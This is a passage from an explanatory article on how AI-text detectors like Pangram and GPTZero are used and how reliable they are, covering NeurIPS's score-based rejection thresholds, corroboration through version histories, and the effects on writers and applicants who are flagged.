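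The web study goes furthest in correcting for errors. It estimates false positives from pages archived before 2022 and recall from four collections of known origin, separately for English and other languages, and adjusts false positive rates for the type of website and the length of the text. It estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The corrected estimates for 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, still ranged from 0.8% to 4.9% depending on how well connected the sites were, so some false positives probably survived the correction. An error of a few percentage points has little effect on an estimate of 24%, but it would matter a great deal to the owners of the flagged pages.

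### How institutions use the scores

NeurIPS has published the most detailed rules for acting on individual scores. Its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, required that people write the papers and use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. In June 2026, the organisers applied Pangram to 969 submissions, with the 100-word windows, and set these thresholds:

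| Share of windows flagged | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo-authored submissions with at least one score this high | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

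The organisers first tested the detector, Pangram, on texts similar to their own. With the default windows, none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness in computing scored 50% or more. The organisers also took ten excerpts from such papers and had a model alter them in ways that the rules allowed or forbade. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted edits, such as proofreading.

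These checks make widespread false rejections very unlikely, but they don't rule out a few. Finding no flags among 159 papers is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.9%, or about 18 of the submissions. Independent errors would hardly ever affect 90% of a paper's windows, but errors could reach that level if the detector consistently misclassified a writer's style. Such a writer had no ordinary right of appeal if their paper was among the 77 that the organisers rejected on the score alone.

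BestHub's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* calls the reasoning behind the rule for authors who denied using AI potentially circular, because a high score makes the denial look false and the apparent falsehood then justifies the rejection. The rule also works against honest authors, because someone who used no AI and truthfully said so faced rejection at a score of 50%, while someone who declared some use could score 75% without consequences under the same table.

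The organisers required a version history for each of the 123 papers in the last group by 15 June. It had to include a version from before any AI use, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper, along with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. The organisers said they might consider equivalent evidence.

A version history is useful because it does not depend on the style of the finished text. Suppose that 80% of people who generated an essay can't produce a version history, and that 10% of honest writers can't either. A missing history then multiplies the odds that the essay was generated by 8, so the chance that a flag is correct rises from 66% to 94%. If the writer does produce a history, the chance falls to 30%. These numbers are invented, but the result depends heavily on the share of honest writers who keep no drafts. If that share were 50%,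 a missing history would add little.

Companies that supply detectors to schools ask for less specific corroboration. GPTZero tells users not to make its result the only basis for punishment, and Las Vergnas notes that Turnitin gives the same warning about adverse decisions on students. Inspera's *AI Content Prediction (Pangram)*, a guide to the detector on an assessment platform, tells institutions to consider the result alongside other indicators in the submission and its academic context. Pangram suggests that a score above 60% often warrants a conversation about how the writer produced the text. It recommends bringing the highlighted segments and a list of typical AI phrases, but these come from the same text that produced the score, so they can guide the conversation but can't corroborate the score.

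Publishers often have no stated standard. NPR reports that a prospective client told the ghostwriter Sally McGraw that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she says she wrote herself. The client told NPR that the decision came down to experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. She now avoids certain words and leaves out some commas, hoping her writing will look human. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, does not screen manuscripts with detectors, although submissions doubled between 2021 and February 2023. He thinks some tools could help editors who check the findings, and that the outcome should be "rejection, not an accusation". A rejection damages a writer's reputation less than an accusation does, but it leaves a wrongly flagged writer with nothing to contest.

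Doing without detectors does not remove the problem either. The master's programme in the admissions study prohibited generative AI from 2023 and required a signed statement from applicants, but it did not screen the essays. Applicants whose essays GPTZero later flagged were still less likely to be admitted, by an estimated 1.5 percentage points per flagged essay after adjusting for the rest of the application. In an experiment, five admissions officers gave markedly lower ratings to essays they thought were generated. Their guesses matched GPTZero's labels with an AUROC of only 0.70, and about a third of the essays they suspected were ones GPTZero had classed as not AI-generated. After seeing the early results, the programme overhauled its admissions process.
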